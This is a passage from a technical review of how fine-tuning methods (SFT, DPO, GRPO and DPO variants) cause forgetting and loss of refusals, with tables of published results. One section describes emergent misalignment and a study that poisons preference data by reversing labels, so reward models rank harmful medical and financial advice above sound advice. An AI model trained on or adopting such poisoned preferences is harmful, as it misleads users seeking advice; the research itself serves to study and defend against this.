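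In an earlier version of the study, a scoring error made Llama look much less safe after legal training than it was. The scoring program missed refusals in which Llama wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, because it searched only for a straight one. Fixing this lowered the share of replies counted as unsafe from 70.2% to 10.2%. When safety seems to collapse suddenly after fine-tuning, reading some of the answers before changing the training can show whether the scoring is wrong.

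Paramkusham then tried three ways to restore or protect safety, using HH-RLHF data. None reduced harmful compliance in Gemma and Llama on average.

DPO on 5,000 pairs after the domain training had almost no effect because it hardly trained the model. The loss stayed at about 0.693, its value when the policy and reference agree on every pair, and accuracy on the preference pairs stayed near 51.5%. This is odd because the policy was the adapted model and the reference was the original, so they should have disagreed from the start. A software fault is possible. Either way, the result provides no evidence on whether a working DPO stage would help.

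Mixing up to 5,000 preferred HH-RLHF answers into the domain training raised the share of replies without a refusal by 9.6 points on average. The effect was very unstable. In three Gemma runs on finance that differed only in seed, this share ended at 2%, 15% and 69.5%. The legal and finance versions used over four times as much domain data as the ordinary runs, which may have added to the damage.

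The third approach was to train a separate safety adapter and add half its weight change to the domain adapter's. Harmful compliance rose by only 1.3 points, but Gemma's TruthfulQA score fell by a further 3.8 points.

The choice of safety data probably explains much of the failure. Most preferred answers in HH-RLHF are helpful replies to ordinary requests, not refusals. Training the original Gemma on them, without any domain data, raised the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%. A developer who wants to preserve refusals needs examples of refusals, and a dataset labeled "safety data" may contain few of them.

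### When the labels favour harmful answers

Forgetting can happen even when every label is right. Labels that reward harmful behaviour can cause a different problem, because training on harmful behaviour in one narrow area can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after supervised training on insecure code made models give harmful answers to general questions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found the same effect in four models after training on each of three narrow datasets, even though some of the models had been pretrained on text chosen to make them better behaved.

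If a clinic's script accidentally swaps the columns for chosen and rejected answers, DPO will train the model to prefer every reply the physicians rejected. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested the effect of a small, narrow dataset with preferences reversed in this way. They made 1,000 preference pairs in either medicine or finance, marking sound advice as worse and plausible but harmful advice as better. In one pair, a parent asks about a toddler's first seizure, and the answer marked as better plays down the need for a doctor.

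They used the pairs to train two reward models and the two language models those reward models were built from. They trained the language models with either DPO on the pairs or SFT on the harmful answers alone. They then tested the models on about 100 new pairs in each of eight fields, including law, careers, sports and home repairs. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer, averaged over the seven fields that weren't in its training data. For the language models, the favoured answer is the one with the higher average log-probability per token.

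| Model | Field of the training pairs | Language model before training | After SFT | After DPO | Reward model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medicine | 26.0% | 53.9% | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Finance | 26.5% | 57.5% | 72.2% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Medicine | 24.3% | 46.7% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Finance | 23.3% | 49.1% | 31.9% | 95.1% |

Before training, neither reward model preferred the harmful answer in any pair. One pass over 1,000 pairs reversed almost all their judgements in fields absent from the training data. (These averages come from the paper's results for each field. Its summary rows differ slightly for two of the reward models.) The comparison with the language models is not exact, because a reward model's score is a direct judgement of quality, while an answer's probability also depends on its wording. That is probably why the untrained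 language models already favoured about a quarter of the harmful answers.

A shift in these probabilities also doesn't mean that the model will write harmful answers. Puri and Prakash asked the trained models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. SFT models gave misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time, while DPO models gave none in 800 attempts. But these questions were far from the training data, and the study didn't test what the models would write when asked for medical or financial advice.

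### Why Qwen changed less under DPO

DPO raised Llama's preference for harmful answers by more than 40 points but Qwen's by less than 9. Puri and Prakash don't identify a cause, but they did measure the angle between each model's internal representations of harmful and sound answers. The angle was 19° in both models before DPO, which widened it to between 51° and 56° in Llama but only to 26° or 27° in Qwen.

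Results in the fields used for training suggest that Qwen learned little from DPO. After DPO on the medical pairs, the rate at which it favoured harmful medical answers rose from 10% to 23%, while Llama's rose from 16% to 69%. If Qwen had learned the harmful preference but kept it within medicine, its medical figure would have been much higher. Qwen is also unlikely to be resistant to harmful training in general, since SFT moved it almost as much as Llama, and the Qwen reward model reversed its preferences. Most likely, about 60 updates at these DPO settings were too few for Qwen. More training might have shifted it as much as Llama, but the study didn't test this.

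### Damage to reward models from harmless labels

A developer who tested the corrupted reward models on a standard benchmark might have noticed little. The Llama reward model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.8% to about 79%, and its safety score fell by 7 to 11 points. Its overall score was still higher than the untouched Qwen reward model's 77.9%. Most of the benchmark's safety questions are of other kinds, and a model can answer those correctly while ranking bad medical advice above good. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy with these reward models, so it is unknown how much of the harmful preference a policy would learn from them through PPO.

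The result of their control experiment is closer to ordinary forgetting. It used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was marked as better, so the labels did not favour harm. After training, the Llama reward model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of all test pairs and 22% of the medical ones, up from none. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the overall figure was 19.4%. The average gap between the model's scores for sound and harmful answers shrank from 37 points to 3, so a much smaller difference in wording could reverse a ranking.

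This damage can happen quickly. In the runs with harmful labels, the gap had fallen to 8 or 9 points after ten updates (160 pairs). The model still ranked more than 90% of the test pairs correctly at that point, so accuracy alone would have shown little sign of the damage.

The reward model may have learned more than politeness from the control. The polite answers were longer and more hedged than the others, and often less specific. The harmful answers in the test set were also more hedged than the sound ones, so a reward model that had learned to score hedging highly would sometimes choose them for that reason. A clinic could realistically get a similar bad result from good labels. If its physicians consistently prefer the kinder of two correct replies, the reward model could learn to score reassurance too highly.

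## Experiments on why training on a model's own outputs forgets less

In Thede and colleagues' audit, supervised training did far more damage than DPO or GRPO. To find out why, several research groups have trained copies of one model on the same prompts, some with supervised learning and others with reinforcement learning. The most common explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on-policy, meaning on answers the model already tends to give. Most of this work rewards correct answers rather than preferred ones, so it is only indirect evidence about preference training.

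### The same tasks with and without reinforcement learning

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 assistant on three narrow tasks: mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calls to other software. GRPO used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. SFT used the same prompts with correct answers, which DeepSeek R1 wrote for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting on six general benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and a programming test.

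When models were trained with GRPO, their general scores barely moved as their accuracy on a new task rose. Models trained with SFT could also learn the tasks, but their general scores fell as they did so, most steeply in mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same contrast when it was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers. On the chemistry questions, SFT's trade-off between new-task accuracy and general scores was much the same at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

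In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested four Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The training tasks were following checkable instructions, answering MMLU questions, and solving Countdown puzzles, which ask for an equation that reaches a target from given numbers. The training sets were narrow but not small, with 10,000 to 13,000 prompts each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the SFT answers, and a program removed the wrong ones. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, which included two safety tests. A negative loss is a slight improvement. REINFORCE is an older on-policy algorithm that does not compare answers within a group.

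| Model and trained task | SFT, gain / loss | REINFORCE, gain / loss | GRPO, gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
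| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO forgot less in all six rows and learned more in three, so its advantage can't come only from gentler training, although that may explain part of the difference on instructions. The effect on ordinary conversation was even larger. The original Llama 8B won 41.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons against GPT-4. After training on Countdown, it won none with SFT and 42.0% with GRPO.

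### Why a model's own answers keep it close to where it started

Suppose a base model gives two correct answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.5. A policy can become perfectly accurate by dropping the wrong answers and keeping the correct ones in their old proportions, 0.8 and 0.2. Its policy-first KL divergence from the base model is then

0.8 log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) = log 2 = 0.69.

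Now suppose the writer of an SFT dataset always gives the second answer. A policy that imitates this writer perfectly is just as accurate, but its divergence is log(1/0.1) = 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that 0.69 is the minimum divergence for a policy that is always correct in this example. The divergence of any such policy equals −log of the base model's chance of being correct, plus the policy's divergence from the filtered base model. For the imitating policy, the second term adds 1.61 to the 0.69 because the policy abandons the answer the base model preferred. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest policy that is always correct. Each round samples from the current policy and moves probability towards the successful samples, so nothing pushes the policy towards an answer the model rarely gives.

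The proof assumes that each round fits the successful samples exactly and that the policies belong to a family that neural networks do not form. Plain gradient steps on this example would not stop at 0.8 and 0.2, because they raise the probability of the likelier correct answer faster. If that answer reached probability 1, the divergence would be log(1/0.4) = 0.92, which is still much less than 2.30, but the policy would produce only one answer.

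The minimum divergence also depends on how often the base model is already correct. If it were correct 1% of the time, even the closest fully accurate policy would have a divergence of 4.6. On-policy training should therefore protect a model best from forgetting when the new task is one it can already partly do.

### Predicting forgetting from KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues used a tiny network to test whether divergence itself accounts for forgetting, because the test required many complete training runs. They first trained the network to recognise clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so many different policies were equally accurate. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Varying the training settings gave about 500 results per method.

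On the digit task, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the reference-first KL divergence, whichever method had trained the network. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (by R²), and the policy-first version explained 93%. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used. In the language models, the reference-first divergence explained 71%, and the paper attributes the looser fit to noise in the estimates.

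The worked example uses the policy-first version because the reference-first one becomes infinite when a policy drops an answer entirely. Both versions rank the policies the same way if the policies keep a little probability on those answers. For example, if both policies leave 1% on the wrong answers, and the imitating policy leaves another 1% on the first correct answer, the reference-first divergence is 3.20 for the imitating policy and 1.61 for the other.

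The correlation could arise because reinforcement learning has some other advantage and also happens to stay close to the starting network. To test this, the researchers ran SFT on correct labels distributed as close as possible to the starting network's own outputs. For each digit image, they took the network's probabilities for the correct labels, rescaled them to add up to one, and sampled training labels from the result. SFT on these "oracle" labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning. They also used SFT to train a network on the outputs of another network trained with reinforcement learning, and the two had the same balance of learning and forgetting. In this toy task, the distribution of the training answers mattered more than the algorithm.

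### On-policy answers, wrong answers and the KL penalty

GRPO differs from SFT in several ways. It trains on the policy's own answers, it makes wrong answers less likely as well as correct ones more likely, and developers often add a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effects of the first two differences.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
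|---|---|---|
| The policy in training | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed data from other models | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO is an offline preference method related to DPO. In this experiment its loss for a pair was

−log σ(log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) − 1),

which contains no reference model. The chosen answers were the SFT answers, and the rejected ones were mistakes by an external model. SimPO moved further from the base model than the on-policy methods at the same accuracy, and it forgot about as much as SFT. REINFORCE, which learned nothing from wrong answers, behaved like GRPO. The on-policy answers therefore made the difference on this task, and the wrong answers did not.

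Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but they explain it differently. Shenfeld and colleagues say that Lai and colleagues credit learning from negative examples, while Chen and colleagues say they credit a form of regularisation that comes from a particular way of estimating advantages. The two descriptions may refer to much the same thing, since comparing each answer with its group's average gives the worse answers a negative weight.

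REINFORCE tests both versions directly. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no advantage estimate, a wrong answer has no effect on the reward part of the update. Chen and colleagues' REINFORCE runs forgot little, as the first table shows, but most of them also learned less than GRPO. On Countdown, Llama gained only 7.5 points with REINFORCE, compared with 60.4 with GRPO, so that run is a weak test of retention. The MMLU results are more convincing, because Llama gained 8.6 points with REINFORCE and lost nothing elsewhere, while with SFT it gained 11.1 and lost 38.5.

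Chen and colleagues also removed GRPO's KL penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.05. Learning and forgetting hardly changed, except when they trained Llama models on instructions. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference model without an explicit penalty.

### How recent the model's own answers have to be

Sampling from the current policy at every step takes a lot of compute, so a developer might prefer to sample once from the original model, keep the correct answers and run ordinary SFT on them. That would be enough to reach the closest accurate policy in the worked example, but it did not prevent forgetting when Chen and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama on MMLU. The model lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO.

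A likely reason is that SFT had only five sampled answers per prompt to learn from. Each was a piece of reasoning that the original model had almost no chance of repeating word for word. Two passes over a fixed set of such texts teach the model to reproduce those texts rather than to preserve the whole distribution they came from. Consistent with this explanation, the measured divergence was 39.3 after SFT on the model's own answers and 4.1 after GRPO. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy, even with ten passes instead of two.

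Generating new answers at the start of each epoch worked much better. The current policy wrote the answers, the program discarded the wrong ones, and SFT continued on the rest. This roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with mild or no forgetting. The method needs no value function or advantage estimates, so it may suit a small organisation if it has a way to check the answers.

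Training a model on its own rewording of someone else's material does not have the same effect. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained assistants on raw documents, either 5,000 invented news articles or 3,226 biomedical texts. In one version, the original model first rephrased every document. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 80.7% on IFEval before training, 65.8% after training on the original news articles and 63.9% after training on the rephrased ones. The rephrasing did not help, perhaps because the content still contradicted what the model would have said.

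### Disputes over the predictor

Chen and colleagues checked the link between divergence and forgetting in their two smallest models and found a correlation of only 0.52. GRPO diverged least and forgot least in all six combinations of model and task. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the one with the larger divergence forgot less in four of the six combinations.

Their figures also show why a developer can't set a single safe limit on how far training moves a model. GRPO moved Llama 70.6 units on Countdown without any loss elsewhere, while SFT on Qwen's own MMLU answers moved Qwen only 3.0 units, with a loss of 14.0 points. Longer answers tend to give larger divergences, so differences between tasks probably weaken the pooled correlation, and it is safer to compare runs on the same task.

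Padmanabhan and colleagues divided the divergence by the number of tokens, which should reduce this problem, and got mixed results. For models trained on the news articles, divergence correlated positively with drops in score on IFEval and a mathematics test, at +0.22 to +0.54. For the biomedical texts, three of the four correlations were negative, the lowest being −0.55. But each correlation came from only six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. All the methods were also supervised, and the biomedical texts often caused little forgetting. These results don't refute the predictor, but they suggest it is too unreliable for choosing between similar supervised runs.

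In the same study, the abilities that fell most were instruction-following, mathematics and programming, which the models' developers had strengthened after pretraining. Across seven benchmarks, the earlier gain correlated with the later loss at 0.56 to 0.98, depending on the model. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pulls an assistant back towards its pretrained state. Both the gain and the loss are calculated from the assistant's score before fine-tuning, so noise in that score inflates the correlation, but gains of 20 points or more are too large for noise to explain. A clinic should therefore test the abilities strengthened after pretraining, because they may be lost even when factual knowledge survives.

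A more basic objection is that Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the wrong prompts. In Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, the researchers argue that forgetting depends on how behaviour changes on the old task, and they prove a limit on the damage. Let B be the range of the old task's reward, H the maximum answer length in tokens, and D the average divergence per token between the earlier policy and the new one, on answers that the earlier policy writes to old prompts. The change in average reward is then at most

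B × √(H × D / 2).

The guarantee is weak for long answers. With a reward between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 500 tokens, D would have to be no more than 0.00001 to rule out a loss of more than 0.05. At D = 0.01 the formula gives a limit of 1.58, which rules out nothing because the reward can't fall by more than 1. Divergence on new prompts may still be informative despite the bound, because the same weight changes affect old and new prompts, and the two divergences can rise together. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task because a general assistant has too many old tasks to measure.

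Luo and colleagues present a stronger challenge to the idea that reinforcement learning is safe. They trained Qwen 3 models that process images and text on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that the models were unlikely to have seen in pretraining. Each had 1,400 to 8,000 training examples, so some were nearly as small as the clinic's. The table shows accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

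| Method | Average just after training on each task | Average after all five tasks | Loss | Average on 11 general benchmarks (59.5 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 44.9 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 | |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 | 50.9 |

All the reinforcement learning methods forgot a good deal, but less than SFT, so the results limit the earlier claim but do not reverse it. Luo and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty on the current task does not reliably improve retention across their three model sizes. But for this model, GRPO with the penalty forgot less and finished with higher accuracy than GRPO without it. They also wrongly associate Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation with GRPO's KL penalty, since Shenfeld and colleagues ran GRPO without one.

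Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, studied a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 assistant trained on science questions. They searched for the attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, that the model relied on to answer. About half of the heads mattered in the original model. Roughly 68% of these still mattered after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT. The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its earlier abilities despite having the larger KL divergence, the reverse of what Shenfeld and colleagues would predict.

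This result comes from a single model, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues give no figures for the divergence. They define it on the retention benchmarks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues used the new task's prompts. They also describe the reinforcement learning model as a continuation of the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by more training. The result could mean that a model can recover old abilities while its wording continues to change, but a developer can't use it to decide which method to start with.

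### Forward and reverse KL in theory

SFT minimises forward KL, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, in which the policy is the first argument. Many researchers would expect minimising reverse KL to cause more forgetting, because it lets a policy concentrate on one kind of answer and stop producing others. Chen and colleagues examined this question using bell curves in place of language models.

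In this experiment, the ideal policy had two peaks, one for old behaviour and one for the new task. When the trained policy could have only one peak, learning the new task meant moving that peak away from the old behaviour. At the same level of learning, overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, so reverse KL forgot slightly more, as is usually expected. When the policy started with two peaks, reverse KL moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one almost unchanged, while forward KL reduced the old overlap by 0.12. The two-peak case is closer to a language model, which has many kinds of behaviour. However, reverse KL also began to forget when the new task was far from both starting peaks.

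Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Suppose a policy gives old behaviour with probability b and new behaviour with probability 1 − b, and the two never overlap. If the model already represents both correctly, the forward KL on new data alone is

log[1 / (1 − b)].

At b = 0.7 this is 1.20, and it reaches zero only when b does, so SFT on new data removes the old behaviour entirely. With reverse KL towards a target that contains a share a of old behaviour, the divergence is

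b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log[(1 − b) / (1 − a)],

which is lowest at b = a. The policy keeps exactly the share the target specifies.

However, the two objectives have different targets, and only the reverse-KL target includes the old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that the share of old behaviour a model keeps after SFT equals the share of old data in its training set, which is the principle behind replay. The theorems are therefore better evidence about the effect of the target than about the effect of the divergence's direction. In reinforcement learning, the old behaviour enters the target through the KL penalty. This doesn't explain why GRPO forgot so little in experiments without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues' result about the closest accurate policy fits those experiments better.

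In this analysis, on-policy training also has a weakness when batches are small. If the policy gives the old behaviour only 1% of the time, a batch of 64 answers has a 53% chance of containing none of it. The update is then based only on the new behaviour.

Neither model of forgetting includes prompts. A language model can respond differently to patient messages and translation requests, so SFT on patient messages does not directly reward it for losing its ability to translate. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does include prompts, and it shows how a teacher who is always right can still cause mistakes. Its simplified model chooses between two meanings, each of which it can express in several styles, and outputs the highest-scoring expression.

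For example, the correct meaning might score 1.0 in every style and the wrong meaning an average of 0.5. If training has raised one expression of the wrong meaning by 0.8, that expression scores 1.3 and the model chooses it. SFT can raise a single expression in this way because it copies the teacher's style as well as the meaning. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct expression equally, so in this model it does not. Liang and colleagues prove that SFT causes errors on the old task, at least over a limited period of training, if the teacher's preference for a style is stronger for one meaning than for the other. The proof assumes exact average updates and a starting model with no style preferences, which no real assistant satisfies. They tested the result only in simulations of the same simplified model.

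### From checkable answers to preferences

Most of these experiments used a reward that was accurate by design, such as one for matching the known answer to a mathematics problem. A clinic could do something similar for its urgency labels by rewarding the policy when it agrees with the physician. But for the wording of a reply, it would need a reward model trained on a small number of comparisons.

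A low divergence from the base model may indicate that the model has kept its old abilities, but it doesn't show that the new behaviour is good, because the reward may be wrong. In the worked example, suppose the reward model also accepts a wrong answer to which the base model gave a probability of 0.1. Filtering now leaves the two correct answers at 0.67 and 0.17 and the wrong one at 0.17. The divergence falls from 0.69 to 0.51, yet the policy is wrong one time in six. Training on on-policy answers also doesn't prevent over-optimisation of a learned reward, or collapses like those in Oh and colleagues' online DPO runs.

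These studies provide little evidence on standard DPO. The closest substitute is SimPO, which Shenfeld and colleagues tested on one task, with rejected answers from another model. Unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model to limit drift. In Thede and colleagues' matched comparison, DPO forgot much less than SFT, even though its preference pairs were fixed in advance. The SimPO result is therefore a poor basis for predicting how much DPO will forget.

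DPO on pairs sampled from the starting model resembles SFT on that model's own answers, so its data might likewise stop matching the model's outputs as training proceeds. Refreshing the SFT answers at each epoch worked, so it may be worth trying with preference pairs, but each refresh would need new judgements from physicians or a reward model. On-policy pairs can also weaken refusals, as happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models on pairs the models had written themselves.

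## Tests of remedies that change the training objective

Many researchers have kept the preference pairs fixed and changed the loss, usually to correct one particular fault of DPO. A DPO step on one pair moves the model's weights along

βσ(−m)(g⁺ − g⁻),

where m is the margin inside σ, and g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. Most of the remedies change part of this expression.

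### Keeping the policy closer to the reference model

The simplest remedy when the policy is too weakly constrained is to raise β, which makes the gradient from each preference pair shrink sooner. However, the policy then learns less, and the margin between preferred and rejected responses still grows if the labels never conflict.

IPO removes that problem by giving the margin a target. Let h be the change in the chosen answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's. The IPO loss is

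(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ plays the role of β. A training step moves the weights along (1/(2τ) − h)(g⁺ − g⁻), so the push weakens as h approaches the target and reverses beyond it. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5, and training stops once the chosen answer has become 148 times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was at the start. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the loss comes from maximising how often the policy's answers would be preferred to those of a fixed policy, minus τ times the KL divergence. This derivation doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, which could help a clinic whose physicians' pooled preferences form cycles.

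*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO's fixed target can leave a pair in the wrong order. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is 8 higher than for the chosen one, and training shifts the gap by exactly its target of 5 in favor of the chosen answer, the rejected answer is still ahead by 3. IPO also constrains only the gap between the two answers, so both can lose probability.

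ε-DPO, which Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, gives each pair its own β. At every step it estimates how the policy would rank the pair if training had used β/(1 + ε) or β/(1 − ε) instead. To imitate the lower value, it moves the policy's token scores slightly further from the reference model's, and to imitate the higher one, slightly closer. The pair then gets whichever β would widen the chosen answer's lead, and the batch average becomes the β for the next step. DPO already computes all the scores this needs, so the extra cost is small.

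Despite its name, this adaptive penalty mostly loosens the restraint. If the calculation used the probabilities of whole answers, it would lower β for every pair with a positive margin and raise it for every pair with a negative one. The token-by-token version only approximates this, but Lee and colleagues found smaller average margins among the pairs that got a higher β. Because training gives most pairs a positive margin, β tends to fall. Suppose ε is 0.01 and in each batch 60% of pairs get the lower value and 30% the higher. β would fall by only 3% over the clinic's ten updates, but to a quarter of its starting value over 470 updates, which is about one pass over UltraFeedback. Lee and colleagues also found that a larger ε made the KL divergence grow faster.

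Two assistants were trained on UltraFeedback, and the results for the older methods come from an earlier paper that used the same setup. AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates adjusted for answer length, and Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests.

| Method | Mistral 7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1% | 12.6% | 7.5 | 26.0% | 22.3% | 8.1 |
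| DPO | 26.8% | 16.3% | 7.6 | 40.3% | 32.6% | 8.0 |
| IPO | 20.3% | 16.2% | 7.8 | 35.6% | 30.5% | 8.3 |
| ε-DPO | 35.6% | 17.2% | 7.8 | 46.4% | 36.7% | 8.0 |

ε-DPO had the highest win rates, while IPO learned less than DPO but did slightly better on MT-Bench. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and four values of β, ε-DPO also reached a higher best win rate than DPO. These results suggest that DPO was too tightly restrained on broad data, which is the opposite of the clinic's likely problem. A higher β also makes the first steps on a pair larger, so ε-DPO strengthens training on pairs the policy still gets wrong. In a small dataset, some of those will be pairs with the wrong label.

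In PPO, the developer can adjust the KL coefficient during training. Schulman and colleagues doubled the coefficient after a round if the measured divergence was more than 1.5 times a target, and halved it if the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5. They measured divergence from the policy before the round. In their robot tests, the best version of this method scored 0.74, compared with 0.82 for clipping. A developer could use the same rule to keep a language model at a chosen divergence from the reference model. The evidence for doing so is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a stronger fixed penalty only worked like stopping earlier, but a KL penalty reduced forgetting in one of Luo and colleagues' models.

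### Raising the chosen answer's probability

In the earlier three-answer example, the near and far policies have the same DPO loss, 0.41, although the near policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.9 and the far one only 0.09. The most direct remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

DPO loss − α log π(y⁺|x).

With α = 0.1, the extra term is 0.01 for the near policy and 0.24 for the far one, so their losses become 0.42 and 0.65.

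The added SFT term contributes αg⁺ to each step. If g⁻ points the same way as g⁺ but is three times as long, the chosen answer gains probability only when α is more than twice βσ(−m). At β = 0.1 and a margin of zero, α has to exceed 0.1. Some software averages the SFT term over tokens, in which case a 300-token reply needs an α 300 times as large for the same effect. As the margin grows during training, the DPO term shrinks but the SFT term does not, so a long run increasingly resembles supervised training on fixed answers, which can cause forgetting.

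DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a penalty only when the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. It subtracts

βλ × max(0, log[π₀(y⁺|x) / π(y⁺|x)])

from the margin inside σ. While the penalty is active, the weight on g⁺ is 1 + λ times as large. With λ = 5, the near policy's loss stays at 0.41 and the far policy's rises to 0.76. However, the policy can cancel the penalty by making the rejected answer even rarer. If the far policy made it 3,125 times less likely, its loss would return to 0.41 with the chosen answer still at 0.09. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the general point that the loss can still reach its minimum by driving the rejected answer to zero, and its experiments found that rejected answers dominate training under DPO-Positive much as they do under DPO. A separate likelihood term doesn't have this loophole.

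*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor f slightly below 1. The step then follows g⁺ − f g⁻, which weakens the push against the rejected answer and so lowers similar chosen answers' probabilities less. If both answers' log-probabilities fall by the same amount t, plain DPO's margin doesn't change, but DPO-Shift's shrinks by β(1 − f)t. At f = 0.95 the effect is slight, with losses of 0.420 for the near policy and 0.424 for the far one. The drawback is a smaller gap between chosen and rejected answers. Yang and colleagues prove this trade-off for a single step when the two gradients overlap, which was true of 71.4% of the UltraFeedback pairs they tested.

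With f set to 1.05, the model soon wrote unreadable text. The formula also explains this result, because at that value the margin rises when both answers become less likely together, and training can lower the loss without limit this way.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on UltraFeedback, each with 16 settings of f, some of which changed during the run. Only ten of the 32 results beat plain DPO on MT-Bench. The best Llama score was 6.74, at f = 0.9, against 6.51 for DPO, but f = 0.95 gave 6.44. With so many settings and only 80 questions in the test, gains of this size could be due to chance. The effect on the chosen answers was much clearer, with a perplexity on held-out pairs of 4.5 for f = 0.95 and 19.0 for DPO. This confirms that the method reduces displacement, but not that it improves the answers. In *ACPO* (2026), which compared such methods on models that process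 images as well as text, DPO-Shift only partly prevented the decline in the chosen answers' implicit reward, and IPO barely changed that reward.

Displacement may come from a small part of each answer. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of it to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. Its regulariser, which acts on low-probability tokens, kept the chosen answers' likelihood roughly constant under DPO. If this holds for specialist text, a developer who monitors only average likelihood may miss the tokens that change most.

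### Combining SFT and DPO in one problem

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, treat SFT as a problem nested inside preference training, which makes the method "bilevel". They minimise

DPO loss + λ(SFT loss − lowest attainable SFT loss) + γ max(0, |g⁻| − |g⁺|).

The second term keeps the policy close to the best possible fit to the example answers. The third term pushes the chosen answer's gradient, g⁺, to be at least as long as the rejected answer's, g⁻. When g⁺ is longer than g⁻, the overlap g⁺·g⁻ must be smaller than |g⁺|², so the chosen answer gains probability. Jian and colleagues describe the third term as a guard against rejected answers gaining probability, but in this case their bound no longer ensures that the rejected answer loses any.

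The method requires a lot of compute for a small organisation. Before each update, it runs several SFT steps to estimate the lowest attainable loss, and the third term requires second derivatives of the model. It also changes the original weights, while LoRA adapters learn the preferences.

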